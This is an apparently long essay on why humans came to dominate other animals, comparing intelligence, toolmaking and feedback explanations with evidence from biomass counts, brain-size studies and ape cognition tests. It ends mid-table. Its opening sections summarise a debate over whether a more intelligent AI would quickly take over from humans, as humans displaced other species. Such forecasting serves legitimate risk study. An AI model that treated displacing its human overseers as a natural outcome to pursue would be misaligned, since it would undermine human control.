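# Intelligence, Tools and Winning in Evolution: Why Humans Dominate and What It Implies for AI

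## The question and what winning means

Humans are the dominant large animals on land. Farmers, hunters and governments decide how much land elephants, wolves and lions keep, and no other animal has comparable control over humans. Evolutionary biologists and archaeologists study how one primate gained this position. People who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) study this too, because the rise of humans is their nearest precedent for the arrival of a new and more capable competitor.

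The remark "Intelligence is the only advantage we have over lions" set off a written exchange between two researchers, Tobias Baumann and Lukas Gloor, on the blog of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on reducing future suffering. In *Tool use and intelligence*, Baumann found the remark confused. He argued that humans beat lions with weapons, which developed through thousands of years of cultural evolution, and that a single human without technology doesn't rule the Earth any more than a lion does.

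There are three competing explanations for human dominance. The first is individual intelligence. Humans can learn, reason and solve new problems better than any lion, and on this view that ability led to spears, fences and rifles. The second is toolmaking. A human without tools is slow, weak and easy prey, so on this view the advantage must lie in objects and procedures outside the body, and in the hands and habits that produce them. The third is feedback, in which better tools helped people make still better tools until a small early lead became enormous.

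What to expect from AI depends on which explanation is right. If humans dominate because of individual intelligence, a machine more intelligent than people already has the decisive advantage, and some writers conclude that such machines would displace humans as humans displaced other animals. If humans dominate because of their tools, the machine must also acquire those tools. Baumann takes this view, arguing that any system that can read Wikipedia has access to a good deal of human knowledge, but that some human knowledge is unwritten and some tools can only be used with a body. Gloor puts more weight on intelligence and expects a quick AI takeover to become more likely as technology advances, because a clever newcomer would then have more tools within reach. If the feedback explanation is right, the thing to watch is how much AI speeds up the building of better AI.

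### Intelligence and power

Part of the disagreement is over words. Gloor at first used "intelligence" to mean the capacity to achieve goals, and said that farming and the printing press had raised it. Baumann wanted to keep the word for innate cognitive ability and call the capacity to achieve goals "power". The distinction matters because if intelligence means the capacity to achieve goals, "humans won because they are intelligent" amounts to "humans won because they are good at winning", and no evidence could count against it.

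Intelligence in the narrower sense is an individual's ability to learn, reason and solve new problems, apart from the tools and knowledge that others have supplied. Power is the ability to change the world towards one's goals, through any combination of intelligence, tools, knowledge and allies. A tool is an object or procedure outside the body that someone uses to reach a goal, such as a spear or the method of hardening its point in a fire. A herder who is given a rifle immediately gains much more power over lions without becoming more intelligent. Intelligence and power do tend to go together, and Baumann agrees that they correlate strongly in the present environment. That doesn't settle whether they were related in the same way when humans had only sticks and stones.

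### Genes, replicators and species

"Winning" also has a technical meaning in evolutionary theory, where it concerns genes. Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits that help their bearers survive and reproduce become more common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells one of Charles Darwin's examples. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, and their pups inherit the long legs. After enough generations, most wolves have long legs. In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced the argument to three conditions: individuals differ, the differences affect survival and reproduction, and offspring tend to share their parents' fitness.

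A gene, for this purpose, is a stretch of DNA that can last through enough generations for selection to act on it. That is roughly how the biologist Richard Dawkins defined it in 1976. Dawkins wanted a more general term as well, and chose "replicator", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) gives in Dawkins's words as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". Taken literally this covers a photocopied shopping list. The replicators that matter to selection are the ones Dawkins called active, whose own properties affect how often copying happens. A replicator in this useful sense does well if its copies last, if there are many of them and if they are accurate. (Accuracy may matter less than Dawkins thought. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that selection needs only some resemblance between parents and offspring.)

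A gene's direct rivals are its alleles, the alternative versions that can occupy the same place on a chromosome. A standard model shows what winning comes to for an allele. Let p be the share of allele A in one generation and q = 1 − p the share of its only rival. Let a, b and c be the fitness of organisms that carry two copies of A, one copy and none. The share of A in the next generation is then

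p′ = (a p² + b p q) / (a p² + 2b p q + c q²)

The numerator represents the copies of A that parents pass on, and the denominator represents the copies of both alleles. With a = 1.2, b = 1.1 and c = 1, A rises from 10% to about 10.9% in one generation and keeps rising until it replaces the other allele. If b is the largest of the three, meaning that organisms with one copy of each allele do best, neither allele wins and both persist.

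Multiplying a, b and c by the same number, say one half, leaves p′ unchanged because the number cancels. The model therefore tracks shares within a population but not the population's size. For example, an allele for keener eyesight could spread through the world's lions while lions were dying out.

Competition between species therefore differs from competition between alleles. In the narrow sense, two species compete when both need the same limited land, water or food. Humans and lions compete in a wider sense that includes killing. No species acts as a single agent with a plan, so Baumann is uneasy about crediting "humans" with the extinction of the megafauna, the large animals of the last ice age. Baumann prefers to say that people came to occupy a new ecological niche, that of a technological civilization, and that some species could not cope with the change. This caution is fair, but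 thousands of separate hunts and land clearances still add up to a result, and one can compare results between species without assuming that anyone intended them.

### Six measures and their winners

The result depends on what one counts: copies, biomass, geographical range, persistence, the extinction of others, or control over what happens to others.

If we count individual cells, microbes win by a wide margin. Magnabosco, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *The biomass and biodiversity of the continental subsurface*, estimate that 2 to 6 × 10²⁹ cells live underground beneath the continents, at least 25 billion billion for every living person. Counting DNA instead narrows the gap. Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell (2015), in *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere*, calculated a lower bound of about 5.3 × 10³¹ megabases (a megabase is a million letters of genetic code). They found that bacteria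 and other prokaryotes, whose cells have no nucleus, hold about as much of it as plants and animals do. Humans are not even the most numerous mammals. An Effective Altruism Forum linkpost, *The global biomass of wild mammals*, gives a figure of about 56 billion wild bats, based on data from a 2023 census, or some seven for each human.

Biomass, the total weight of living matter, allows a fairer comparison between a bacterium and a whale. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) drew on hundreds of studies to estimate it for every kingdom of life. The estimates are in gigatonnes of carbon (Gt C), or billions of tonnes, and count only the carbon in living bodies so that differences in water content don't affect the comparison. Magnabosco and colleagues have since lowered the figure for microbes, and *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues,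 2023) made a more detailed count of mammals, in live weight. The linkpost divides live weight by six to convert it to carbon, so that the old and new mammal figures can be compared.

| Group | 2018 estimate (Gt C) | Later estimate (Gt C) |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 450 | |
| Bacteria | 70 | 23 to 31, including archaea |
| Archaea (microbes similar in form to bacteria) | 7 | included above |
| All animals | 2 | |
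| Livestock | 0.1 | 0.105 |
| Humans | 0.06 | 0.065 |
| Wild mammals | 0.007 | 0.010 |

The microbial numbers are the least certain. Bar-On and colleagues allowed that their estimate for bacteria could be too high or too low by a factor of ten, and the lower total from 2018 falls within that range. Humans make up roughly one part in nine thousand of all living matter, and no plausible correction would raise that share much. Trees make up about 60% of all living matter, according to *The Woody Planet*. A single species of Antarctic krill, a crustacean a few centimetres long, has a biomass of 0.05 Gt C, close to that of humanity.

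Among mammals, humans look formidable. Greenspoon and colleagues estimated that people weigh about 390 million tonnes, compared with about 20 million for all wild land mammals (range 13 to 38 million) and 40 million for all marine mammals. The Weizmann Institute's *The Weight of Responsibility* (2023), which announced the census, reports that domestic dogs weigh as much as all wild land mammals combined. It also puts cattle at 420 million tonnes, so if biomass is the measure of success, cattle are more successful than humans.

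Ranking species by geographical range gives yet another order. *Livestock–wildlife interactions* reports that livestock production takes up more than a quarter of the planet's land surface, but no one would count this as dominance by sheep. About two million Arctic terns fly from pole to pole each year, farther than any other animal travels. They are so light, though, that their combined movement, in tonnes times kilometres, is only about half that of the world's grey wolves. Both figures come from *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined*. As that title states, humans rank first when distance is weighted by mass and marine animals are excluded.

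Humans are far behind prokaryotes on persistence. According to Landenmark and colleagues, prokaryotes appeared at least three billion years before plants and animals, and they still exist today. *Homo sapiens* has so far lasted about a ten-thousandth of that time.

The number of extinctions a species causes is a more promising measure, because it at least concerns what one species does to another. Bar-On and colleagues write that about half of all land mammal species heavier than 40 kilograms died out between roughly 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, and that human activity contributed. They estimate that the biomass of wild land mammals has fallen about sevenfold since before those extinctions, from 0.02 to 0.003 gigatons of carbon, while the total mass of mammals, including humans and their livestock, has risen about fourfold. *Circling the drain* reports that a little under 700 vertebrate species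 are recorded as having gone extinct or surviving only in captivity in the last 520 years.

The sevenfold figure depends on a weak baseline. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* traces it to a single 2008 reconstruction, whose author described the inputs only as the most reasonable ones available, and objects that many who repeat the comparison ignore its uncertainty. If the ancient herds were larger than the reconstruction assumes, the fall was steeper and the growth in total mammal mass smaller, but the direction of the change is not in much doubt.

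Even a perfect record of extinctions would be a flawed measure of winning, though. Rats that came ashore from ships have wiped out island birds, but nobody thinks rats dominate the planet. The record would count a species that destroys another by accident, such as by eating its eggs or clearing its forest, but not one that has complete power over another's survival and lets it live.

### Wheat and chickens

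The remaining measure is control, and wheat and chickens show that a species can have little of it while doing very well on the others. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that crops, of which wheat is one of the most widely grown, contain about 10 Gt of carbon, more than 150 times as much as humanity. Domesticated poultry, most of it chickens, outweighs all wild birds together by a factor of about three. Wheat and chickens both live on every continent where people farm. By number of copies, biomass or range, both have been very successful over the past ten thousand years.

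Wheat genes owe their success to farmers. Genes never copy themselves unaided; they need molecular machinery, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares to a photocopier. Wheat genes have come to rely on people as well. Early farmers found it easier to gather grain from plants that held their ripe seed on the ear, so they sowed more seed from those plants, and the trait spread. Wheat gained copies this way, but the same trait left it bad at scattering its own seed, so it lost what little independence it had.

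When the interests of farmers and the species they raise conflict, the farmers prevail. A farmer decides whether a field carries wheat or maize next year. Breeders have produced meat chickens that grow large enough to slaughter within weeks, and when bird flu reaches a farm, the usual response is to kill the whole flock. Nothing chickens do has a comparable effect on the number of humans.

Humans and wheat depend on each other, but humans have more control over the relationship. People perhaps work for wheat, since they plough, water and weed for it and guard it against mice. Farming also changed how humans live, and a sudden loss of cereals would starve a large part of the population. But if a better crop came along, people could abandon wheat within a few seasons, and the wheat could not stop them. Humans have similar control over some wild species that have prospered around them. The Weizmann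 Institute notes that white-tailed deer and wild boar rank highest by biomass among wild land mammals, partly because of human activity. People in some areas now regard them as pests, and hunters and hunting laws largely determine how many deer there will be.

### Dominance

The outcome to explain is dominance, meaning one species' ability to settle conflicts with other species over land, resources and survival in its own favour. Number of copies, biomass and extinctions can be evidence of dominance, but they don't define it. The collapse of wild mammals alongside the growth of herds and cities is strong evidence of human dominance.

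Dominance is an ability, so a species can have it without fully using it. Lions survive in Africa's reserves even though people could kill them all. Dominance is also relative to an opponent. Humans dominate lions, elephants and whales, but they have had much less success against rats and mosquitoes. They have eradicated smallpox, but the contest with most disease-causing microbes is still undecided. The claim that humans rule the Earth is therefore an exaggeration, though it is roughly true that they decide the fate of most other large animals. They can do so as groups with equipment and institutions, unlike the lone, unarmed human in Baumann's example.

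The definition mentions neither intelligence nor tools, which is useful, since otherwise it would hand the victory to one of the explanations in advance. It does allow one simple check on all of them, which is timing. The candidate causes appeared far apart:

- First stone tools: about 3.3 million years ago, or 2.6 million without the earliest, disputed finds
- Marked growth of the brain: from about 2 million years ago
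- *Homo sapiens*: about 300,000 years ago
- Farming: about 11,000 years ago
- Industry: from about 1760

The date for *Homo sapiens* comes from *Environmental changes and the emergence of zoonoses*, which also reports that the human population took barely two centuries to grow from one billion to eight billion. The farming and industrial eras together make up less than 4% of the time since the species appeared.

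## Intelligence as the explanation

The statement that humans dominate because they are intelligent can be read as a general rule, that more intelligent species tend to defeat less intelligent ones, or as a claim about humans alone, that intelligence put them in control. The claim about humans could be true even if the general rule is false, just as venom explains how a cobra kills although most predators have none.

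Comparisons between many species can test the general rule, but they are less useful for the claim about humans, because no other living species comes close to human intelligence. That claim needs evidence about what only human minds can do.

### Extinctions without intelligence

Organisms without brains have caused enormous extinctions. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use this fact in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* to argue against the idea that a superintelligent AI would naturally wipe out a less intelligent humanity. In their example, plants spread and diversified quickly on land in the Late Devonian, roughly 370 million years ago. The plants changed the atmosphere, which was probably one cause of a mass extinction that removed three quarters of all species, presumably including many animals more intelligent than the plants. One hypothesis is that roots broke up rock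 and released nutrients, which rivers carried to the sea. The nutrients fed algal blooms, which used up the oxygen in the water as they rotted.

Richards and colleagues list three ways one species can drive another to extinction: competing with it for resources, hunting or over-consuming it, and altering the climate or habitat. Cleverness has an obvious use only in hunting, since plants can do the other two.

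The Devonian example refutes the idea that extinctions happen because clever species wipe out stupid ones, but it is weaker evidence against a claim about dominance. Many kinds of plant altered the air and the sea over millions of years, and none of them could have spared a particular fish. Richards and colleagues would probably object to the word "dominance", because biologists mostly use it for relations within a species and because they see species as a web with no top or bottom. But saying that humans control what happens to elephants doesn't require ranking all of life.

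They also write that they know of no nonhuman species that has driven a less intelligent one to extinction. The dingo is a possible exception. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) mentions a hypothesis that dingoes displaced thylacines and Tasmanian devils from mainland Australia partly because dingoes have larger brains. However, the dingoes' ancestors had probably crossed the sea with people.

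Those who credit intelligence usually reply that humans have a much larger lead than other animals do. Between most animals the gap in intelligence is small, and armour, poison or fast breeding easily outweighs it. In Australia, the introduced cane toad poisons predators that eat it, though they are surely cleverer than it is. An animal the size of a rhinoceros and twice as intelligent could not track or trap a rhinoceros, or plan around everything it can do, but humans can because they are so much further ahead.

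That may well be right, but it replaces the general rule with a threshold above which intelligence outweighs everything else, and only one living species has passed it. Comparisons between other species can't confirm that such a threshold exists, but they can still show whether smaller differences in intelligence help an animal.

### Brain size as a stand-in

No one has given the same intelligence test to hundreds of wild species, so researchers mostly measure brains. Larger animals have larger brains, and the usual way to remove the effect of body size is to fit a line through many species and see how far each one lies above or below it. If B is brain mass and M is body mass, relative brain size is

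r = log B − (α + β log M)

where α and β describe the fitted line. In mammals β is about two thirds. A mammal eight times as heavy as its relative should therefore have a brain about four times as heavy, and if the brain is six times as heavy, it is half as large again as expected.

Brain size is a doubtful measure of intelligence. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* (2024) reports tests on 203 birds from 15 species of perching birds. Species with larger brains were better at working out how to extract hidden food, and had been seen making more technical inventions in the wild. Brain size did not predict how well the birds learned associations, reversed them or controlled their impulses. A 2025 *NSF Workshop Report* on animal intelligence calls brain size a rough first measure for comparing close relatives, but one that may fail between distant groups,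 partly because some brains pack in neurons far more densely than others. Among octopuses, squid and their relatives, which are only distantly related to birds, *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (2026) found no sign that larger-brained species had more varied ways of feeding or defending themselves, but much of the behavioural data was missing.

### Animals in new places

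People have released animals in thousands of places where their species had never lived. Some of these populations survived and others died out, which makes the releases a natural experiment in how animals cope with new environments. In *Big brains, enhanced cognition, and response of birds to novel environments* (2005), Daniel Sol and colleagues analysed more than 600 releases of birds and found that species with relatively large brains established themselves more often. These species also invented new ways of feeding more often, which suggests that larger brains helped by making behaviour more flexible.

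Sol, Bacher and colleagues (2008), in *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments*, repeated the test on about 440 releases of 66 mammal species. An introduction counted as a success if it left a lasting population, and about 77% did. If s is the chance of success, their statistical model has the form

log(s / (1 − s)) = constant + k r + other factors

so a positive k means that a larger relative brain raises the odds. Some species and regions appear in the data many times, and relatives resemble one another, so the model also allowed releases of related species, and releases in the same region, to have similar outcomes. Without the other factors, k came to 1.45 with a standard error of 0.64. That is positive, but the data fit anything from a slight effect to a strong one. Relative brain size still mattered after Sol and colleagues allowed for the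 number of animals released and the range of habitats each species uses. The number released was the stronger predictor. Absolute brain size made no difference, so an elephant has no advantage over a rat merely because its brain is heavier.

*Smart Moves* extends the pattern to amphibians and reptiles. Larger-brained species did better in six of the seven regions it covers. In Australasia, smaller-brained species did better, perhaps because food is scarce there and brains need a lot of energy. Fish may not follow the pattern at all. Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species* summarises John Drake's analysis of 39 introduced species, in which fecundity and parental investment predicted success but brain size did not.

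Animals can also survive in difficult places without a large brain. Many birds that live year-round in cold, changeable regions have large brains for their size, but *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* cites grouse as birds that live there without one. So intelligence, as far as brain size measures it, seems to be one useful trait among several. It helps animals settle in, but that is far less than controlling what happens to the species already there.

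### Brains and extinction

If intelligence helps a species survive, large-brained species should be less likely to die out. That seems to have been true of carnivores for most of the past 40 million years. UT Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores* describes Eric Abelson's study of 224 species, from extinct bear dogs to living wolves, over the period up to 12,000 years ago. Species with relatively large brains were much less likely to go extinct in any given stretch of time. The advantage was clear for weasel-sized animals and nearly disappeared in the largest tenth of species.

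Dembitzer and colleagues compared 291 living mammal species with 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, as people spread over the world. Brains do not fossilise, so they measured the volume of the space inside the skull. Living species had brains 83% larger than extinct species of the same body size when they used a single line relating brain size to body size for all mammals. The difference fell to 53% when they gave each order, such as primates or carnivores, its own baseline, and to 14% when they corrected for how all the species are related.

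The figure falls so far because many of the extinct species belonged to small-brained groups, including giant ground sloths, armoured relatives of the armadillo and giant marsupials. These groups lived mainly in South America and Australia, where animals had no experience of human hunters and where, on some accounts, the climate changed more severely. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the 83% is due to brain size and how much to where the animals lived. Body size was also a much better predictor than brain size. Adding brain size to the model raised the share of variation explained only from 81% to 84%, though the larger model was clearly better by the usual statistical criterion.

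Among mammals alive today, by contrast, species with larger brains tend to be more vulnerable to extinction. In *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016) scored 474 living species from 0 to 4 according to their place on the Red List, the international register of threatened species. They then tested how well 36 possible chains of cause and effect fitted the data. In the chains that fitted best, a larger brain had no direct effect on the risk of extinction. But species with larger brains tended to have longer pregnancies and wean their young later, and species that breed slowly are in more danger.

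The link between slow breeding and extinction risk also held among the 228 species that people hunt or otherwise exploit. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues found no such link among the 40 species that suffer from habitat loss without being hunted, though the sample was small. In primates, they found that larger brains were linked to higher extinction risk even after accounting for slow breeding. Abelson had found a similar result for several hundred living mammal species, and according to Stanford, small species with relatively large brains seemed to be most at risk.

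*Assessing patterns of extinction risk amongst mammal species in Nigeria* (Asanbe, 2026) is consistent with these results. It examined 314 species and nine measures of threat, from farming to climate change, and found that brain mass was the most consistent predictor of risk. The result is not directly comparable with the others because Asanbe used brain mass rather than relative brain size and filled a few gaps in the data with values from related species.

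These findings are compatible if a large brain helps each animal survive but makes a population slower to replace its dead. When deaths are few and the problems are new, such as a strange food or an unknown predator, the survival benefit can outweigh the slower replacement. When people with guns and bulldozers kill adults faster than the survivors can raise young, intelligence helps little. The 2016 comparison also left out already extinct species, so it may have missed the small-brained mammals least able to live alongside humans. Chimpanzees are endangered and rats are not, which is the opposite of what we would expect if more intelligent species generally won.

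### The price of learning

Many lineages have not evolved greater intelligence, though natural selection should have favored it in nearly all of them if it were always a net advantage. One reason is that a large brain needs a lot of energy. The human brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses nearly 20% of the body's energy.

Breeding experiments can measure the drawbacks of better learning more directly than comparisons between species can. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki let fruit flies choose between laying eggs on orange-flavoured and pineapple-flavoured food, one of which had been made bitter. They later offered both foods without the bitterness and bred only from eggs laid on the one that had never been bitter, which favoured flies that remembered. Within about 15 generations the flies learned markedly better. Mery and Kawecki reported in *A fitness cost of learning ability in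 Drosophila melanogaster* (2003) that, when food was short, larvae from the better-learning lines survived less well in competition with another strain than larvae from ordinary lines did.

*Learning ability and longevity* (Burger, Kolß et al., 2008) found a drawback in adult flies too. Flies bred for learning lived about 15% less long than ordinary flies, and flies that other breeders had selected for long life learned almost 40% less well when young. Flies evidently have enough genetic variation to become better learners in a few months of breeding. If they have not done so in the wild, it is probably because better learning isn't worth it for most flies.

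Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues did a similar experiment with guppies in 2013, breeding some lines for large brains and others for small ones. After two generations, the brains of the large-brained lines were about 9% larger than those of the small-brained lines. The large-brained fish had smaller guts and 19% fewer offspring, but the females did better in a test of learning to tell numbers of objects apart. The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that this showed better learning. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013). By the fifth generation, the difference in brain size had grown to 15.4%, but *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* found that larger brains made no difference to how the fish approached a harder task, in which the rewarded choice kept switching.

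The disadvantages of fast learning are not always large. Parasitoid wasps lay their eggs in or on other insects, and those bred for fast learning lived as long and laid as many eggs as ordinary ones. *What are the costs of learning?* found only that the ability slowly faded once selection stopped, a sign of some small disadvantage. Quick learners can do worse in the wild, though. In *The quick are the dead*, pheasants that were slow to unlearn an association survived longer after release than those that unlearned it quickly. The same paper notes that large-brained guppies survived better alongside predators, so even within one species the value of a better brain depends on the predators an animal faces.

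### The cognitive niche

The general rule is therefore weak, but the human case does not depend on it. The best-known argument that intelligence caused human dominance comes from the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore. They proposed in 1987 that humans had entered the "cognitive niche", a way of life in which an animal survives by reasoning about causes. The psychologist Steven Pinker developed the idea in *The cognitive niche* (2010).

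Pinker begins with the fact that, apart from fruit, almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism that would be better off keeping it. Plants defend themselves with poisons, thorns and shells, and animals run, hide or fight. When a predator evolves to run faster, its prey eventually do too. Attack and defence both change at the speed of natural selection, so neither side stays ahead for long.

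An animal that understands causes can change its attack much sooner than one that relies on natural selection. It can notice that deer follow the same path to water, infer that they will be there tomorrow, and dig a pit. It can drive a herd towards a cliff, put poison on an arrow, or soak and cook a plant until the toxin is gone. None of these methods requires a new gene. The deer's defences evolved against wolves, and natural selection will need many generations to produce a defence against pits.

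The model of allele shares from the previous section shows how large the difference in speed can be. Suppose that some deer carry an allele that makes them wary of disturbed ground, and that each copy raises fitness by 10%, so that a = 1.21, b = 1.1 and c = 1. The ratio of this allele to its rival, p/q, then grows by a factor of 1.1 in each generation. For the allele to rise from 1% to 99%, the ratio has to grow from 1/99 to 99, which takes

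ln(9,801) / ln(1.1) ≈ 96 generations

At five years per generation, that takes nearly 500 years. For elephants, at about 25 years per generation, it takes 2,400 years. The hunters will have developed new methods long before then.

Pinker adds that people can share knowledge without losing it. A hunter who explains how to make a trap still knows how to make it, whereas one who gives away meat has less left. Language and cooperation therefore make reasoning more valuable, and reasoning gives people more to talk about and trade. On this account, intelligence, language and social life evolved together, each favouring the others. To explain why apes or dolphins didn't evolve this kind of intelligence first, Pinker argues that human ancestors already had grasping hands, lived in groups and ate some meat, so even a slightly better understanding of causes helped them immediately.

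The pattern of ancient extinctions gives the theory some support. If humans had an advantage because they attacked in ways prey had not had time to adapt to, animals that met skilled hunters suddenly should have suffered most. More large mammals died out in the Americas and Australia than in Africa, where they had lived beside humans and their ancestors for far longer. The changing climate makes this comparison harder to interpret, as it does in the study of brain sizes.

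However, prey are less helpless than the theory implies. In *Recolonizing carnivores and naive prey* (2001), Joel Berger and colleagues studied moose in places where wolves and bears had returned after a long absence. At first the moose were easy to kill. But mothers that had lost calves to wolves soon became very alert to howling, without any genetic change. Learning to fear a howl is much simpler than working out what a pit is for, so such learning narrows the gap in speed without closing it.

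A more serious difficulty is that the cognitive niche includes techniques people learn from one another as well as individual intelligence. Critics of Pinker reply that most of these techniques are too complicated for any one person to have worked out. Tooby, DeVore and Pinker can answer that somebody had to understand enough to invent each part, and that learners need intelligence too.

The timing is also a problem for the theory. Human brains began growing markedly long before farming and industry, and the eightfold growth of the human population was presumably not matched by an eightfold improvement in brains. Intelligence may have been necessary for these changes, but it can't by itself explain why human control over other species grew slowly for so long and then so fast.

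### Two-year-olds and apes

If causal reasoning sets humans apart, they should beat other apes at it before they have had much help from other people. Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues published the largest direct test of this kind in 2007, in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same set of tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged about two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries in Africa and Indonesia, and the chimpanzees were between 3 and 21 years old.

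Ten of the sixteen tasks were about the physical world. Participants had to track a reward as an experimenter moved it between cups, pick the larger of two quantities, infer from a rattle which cup was full, or use a stick to pull in something out of reach. The other six were social and included following someone's gaze, understanding a pointing finger and copying a demonstrated solution.

On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees both succeeded in about 68% of trials and orangutans in about 59%. On the social tasks, children scored about 74% and the two ape species between 33% and 36%. The gap was widest in social learning, where participants watched someone get a reward out of a container and then tried it themselves. Most children copied the method, but hardly any apes did. On the stick task, however, chimpanzees succeeded in about three quarters of trials and children in about a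 quarter.

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that young humans have a special set of skills for learning from other people, rather than more intelligence of every kind, and that their other cognitive advantages develop from these skills. This is evidence against a simple version of the intelligence explanation, in which humans are better at reasoning from the start.

Most criticism of the comparison concerns its fairness. Frans de Waal, Christophe Boesch and colleagues objected in 2008 that the children had a tester of their own species who spoke to them, and a parent close by, while the apes faced a member of another species through a barrier. In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (2017), David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins argued more broadly that children grow up among adults who point at things and show them how objects work, while the sanctuary apes, many of them orphans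 of the bushmeat trade, did not. A difference in upbringing could therefore be mistaken for a difference between species.

General discomfort with humans can't be the whole explanation, because human experimenters also ran the physical tasks, in which the chimpanzees did about as well as the children. But following a pointing finger requires some understanding of people, unlike judging which pile of food is larger. The objection is therefore strongest for the tasks in which the gap appeared.

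The battery may also be too coarse. Vanessa Schmitt and colleagues gave it to baboons and macaques in 2012, and the monkeys did about as well as the apes on most tasks, despite having much smaller brains. Simone Pika and colleagues adapted it for eight hand-raised ravens in 2020, and by four months old the birds scored much like adult apes on most of it. If the tasks barely separate a macaque from a chimpanzee, a tie between a chimpanzee and a child is weak evidence that the two reason equally well about the physical world.

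A test of toddlers can show that the human talent for learning from others appears before school and fluent speech. But even a perfect test couldn't show that adult humans reason about causes no better than chimpanzees do, because a child of two and a half has most of its mental development still to come, while many of the chimpanzees tested were adolescents or adults. Human dominance also depends on adults rather than toddlers. Testing adults would have the opposite problem. They have already learned number words, diagrams and decades of other people's solutions, so their scores would measure that learning along with individual intelligence.

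Victoria Wobber, Herrmann and colleagues partly filled the gap with *Differences in the early cognitive development of children and great apes* (2014). They tested children, chimpanzees and bonobos between two and four years old, and followed a group of young apes for three years. At two, the children did as well as the apes on the physical tasks and better on the social ones. By four, the children did better on both, while the apes' performance had stayed roughly the same. The older children had also had two more years of conversation, toys and instruction, so their lead could come from a maturing brain, from what other people had taught them, or from both.

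## Tool-making as the explanation

One reason to credit human dominance to tools is that knowledge can be of little use without them. A hunter who knows where deer will be tomorrow gains little from knowing it if he has nothing to dig a pit with. A bolder version of this view holds that human ancestors began making tools when their brains were still about the size of a chimpanzee's, and that the tools then made the benefits of larger brains outweigh their drawbacks. If so, human intelligence is partly a product of toolmaking and can't be the original cause of human success.

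### Using tools and making them

Biologists tend to define tool use strictly. *Dog Stick Chewing* describes the definition by Robert Shumaker and colleagues as widely used. It requires an animal to directly handle an object outside its body, use it to change something else (or itself) more efficiently, and be responsible for pointing it the right way. A chimpanzee that pushes a stick into a termite mound and pulls it out covered in termites clearly qualifies. A chimpanzee that smashes a nut against a fixed rock is a borderline case. According to *Robot tool use*, some researchers would count this, while others would require the animal to hit the nut with the rock.

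On a strict reading, a hunter's pit isn't a tool either, because nobody handles it while it works. Pits, fences and cooking matter too much to human dominance to leave out, which is a good reason to keep the broader meaning of the word, which covers procedures and doesn't require anyone to hold the tool. (The philosopher Magnus Vinding goes further and counts mental abilities as tools.)

Tool manufacture means changing an object so that it works as a tool, or works better as one. *Cross-Cultural Differences in the Generation of Novel Ideas in Middle Childhood* lists four ways to do it: detach the object from something, remove material from it, reshape it, or combine it with something else. Some capuchin monkeys in Brazil come close to this. They bang quartz cobbles together, possibly to get at trace nutrients, and knock off sharp flakes much like those that early human relatives made. But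 it is hard to call this manufacture, because the monkeys don't use the flakes (Proffitt, Haslam and colleagues, 2018, *Revisiting Panda 100, the first archaeological chimpanzee nut-cracking site*).

People also use tools to make other tools, as when they cut a spear shaft with a stone axe, and nearly every tool people use today depends on this. Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows*, call it constructive tool use and distinguish it from sequential tool use, in which an animal uses one tool to fetch another. They gave seven captive New Caledonian crows a short stick and put longer sticks and some food out of reach inside tubes. In the hardest version, a crow had to use the short stick to pull out a medium one, the medium stick to pull out the longest, and the longest to get the food. Four crows solved this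 repeatedly. Their behaviour is a borderline case because they used tools to get other tools but didn't make or alter anything.

### Tools before brains

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin argued that walking upright freed the hands of human ancestors to make and throw things. Males who fought with stones and clubs no longer needed large canine teeth, so the teeth shrank. The anthropologist Sherwood Washburn extended the argument to brains in his 1960 article *Tools and Human Evolution*. By then, fossils from Africa had shown that small-brained creatures walked upright, and some of these fossils lay near simple stone tools. Washburn concluded that toolmaking came before large brains and changed which traits natural selection favoured. Once a group lived partly by its tools, individuals who made and used them better left more offspring.

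Tools may also have contributed to larger brains by changing how our ancestors ate. Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, reviews evidence that cutting and pounding food makes it much easier to chew. Human ancestors who prepared food this way could manage with smaller teeth and jaws. A richer diet also allowed a smaller gut, and one well-known hypothesis is that the energy this saved went to the brain.

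Washburn's order of events has held up well. The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old. They include flakes more than ten centimetres long, much larger than the fragments chimpanzees knock off by accident. *Parsimony, homology and the continuity of stone tool use* notes that researchers still dispute the site's age and context. Even without Lomekwi, tools from Nyayanga, also in Kenya, are about 2.9 million years old.

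Nobody knows which species made the Lomekwi tools. The candidates are all hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. The best known is *Australopithecus afarensis*. Another is *Kenyanthropus platyops*, whose one crushed skull seems to have held a brain of similar size. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) gives the average volumes below. The dates are approximate.

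| Species | Lived (million years ago) | Average brain volume (ml) | Skulls measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | today | 405 | |
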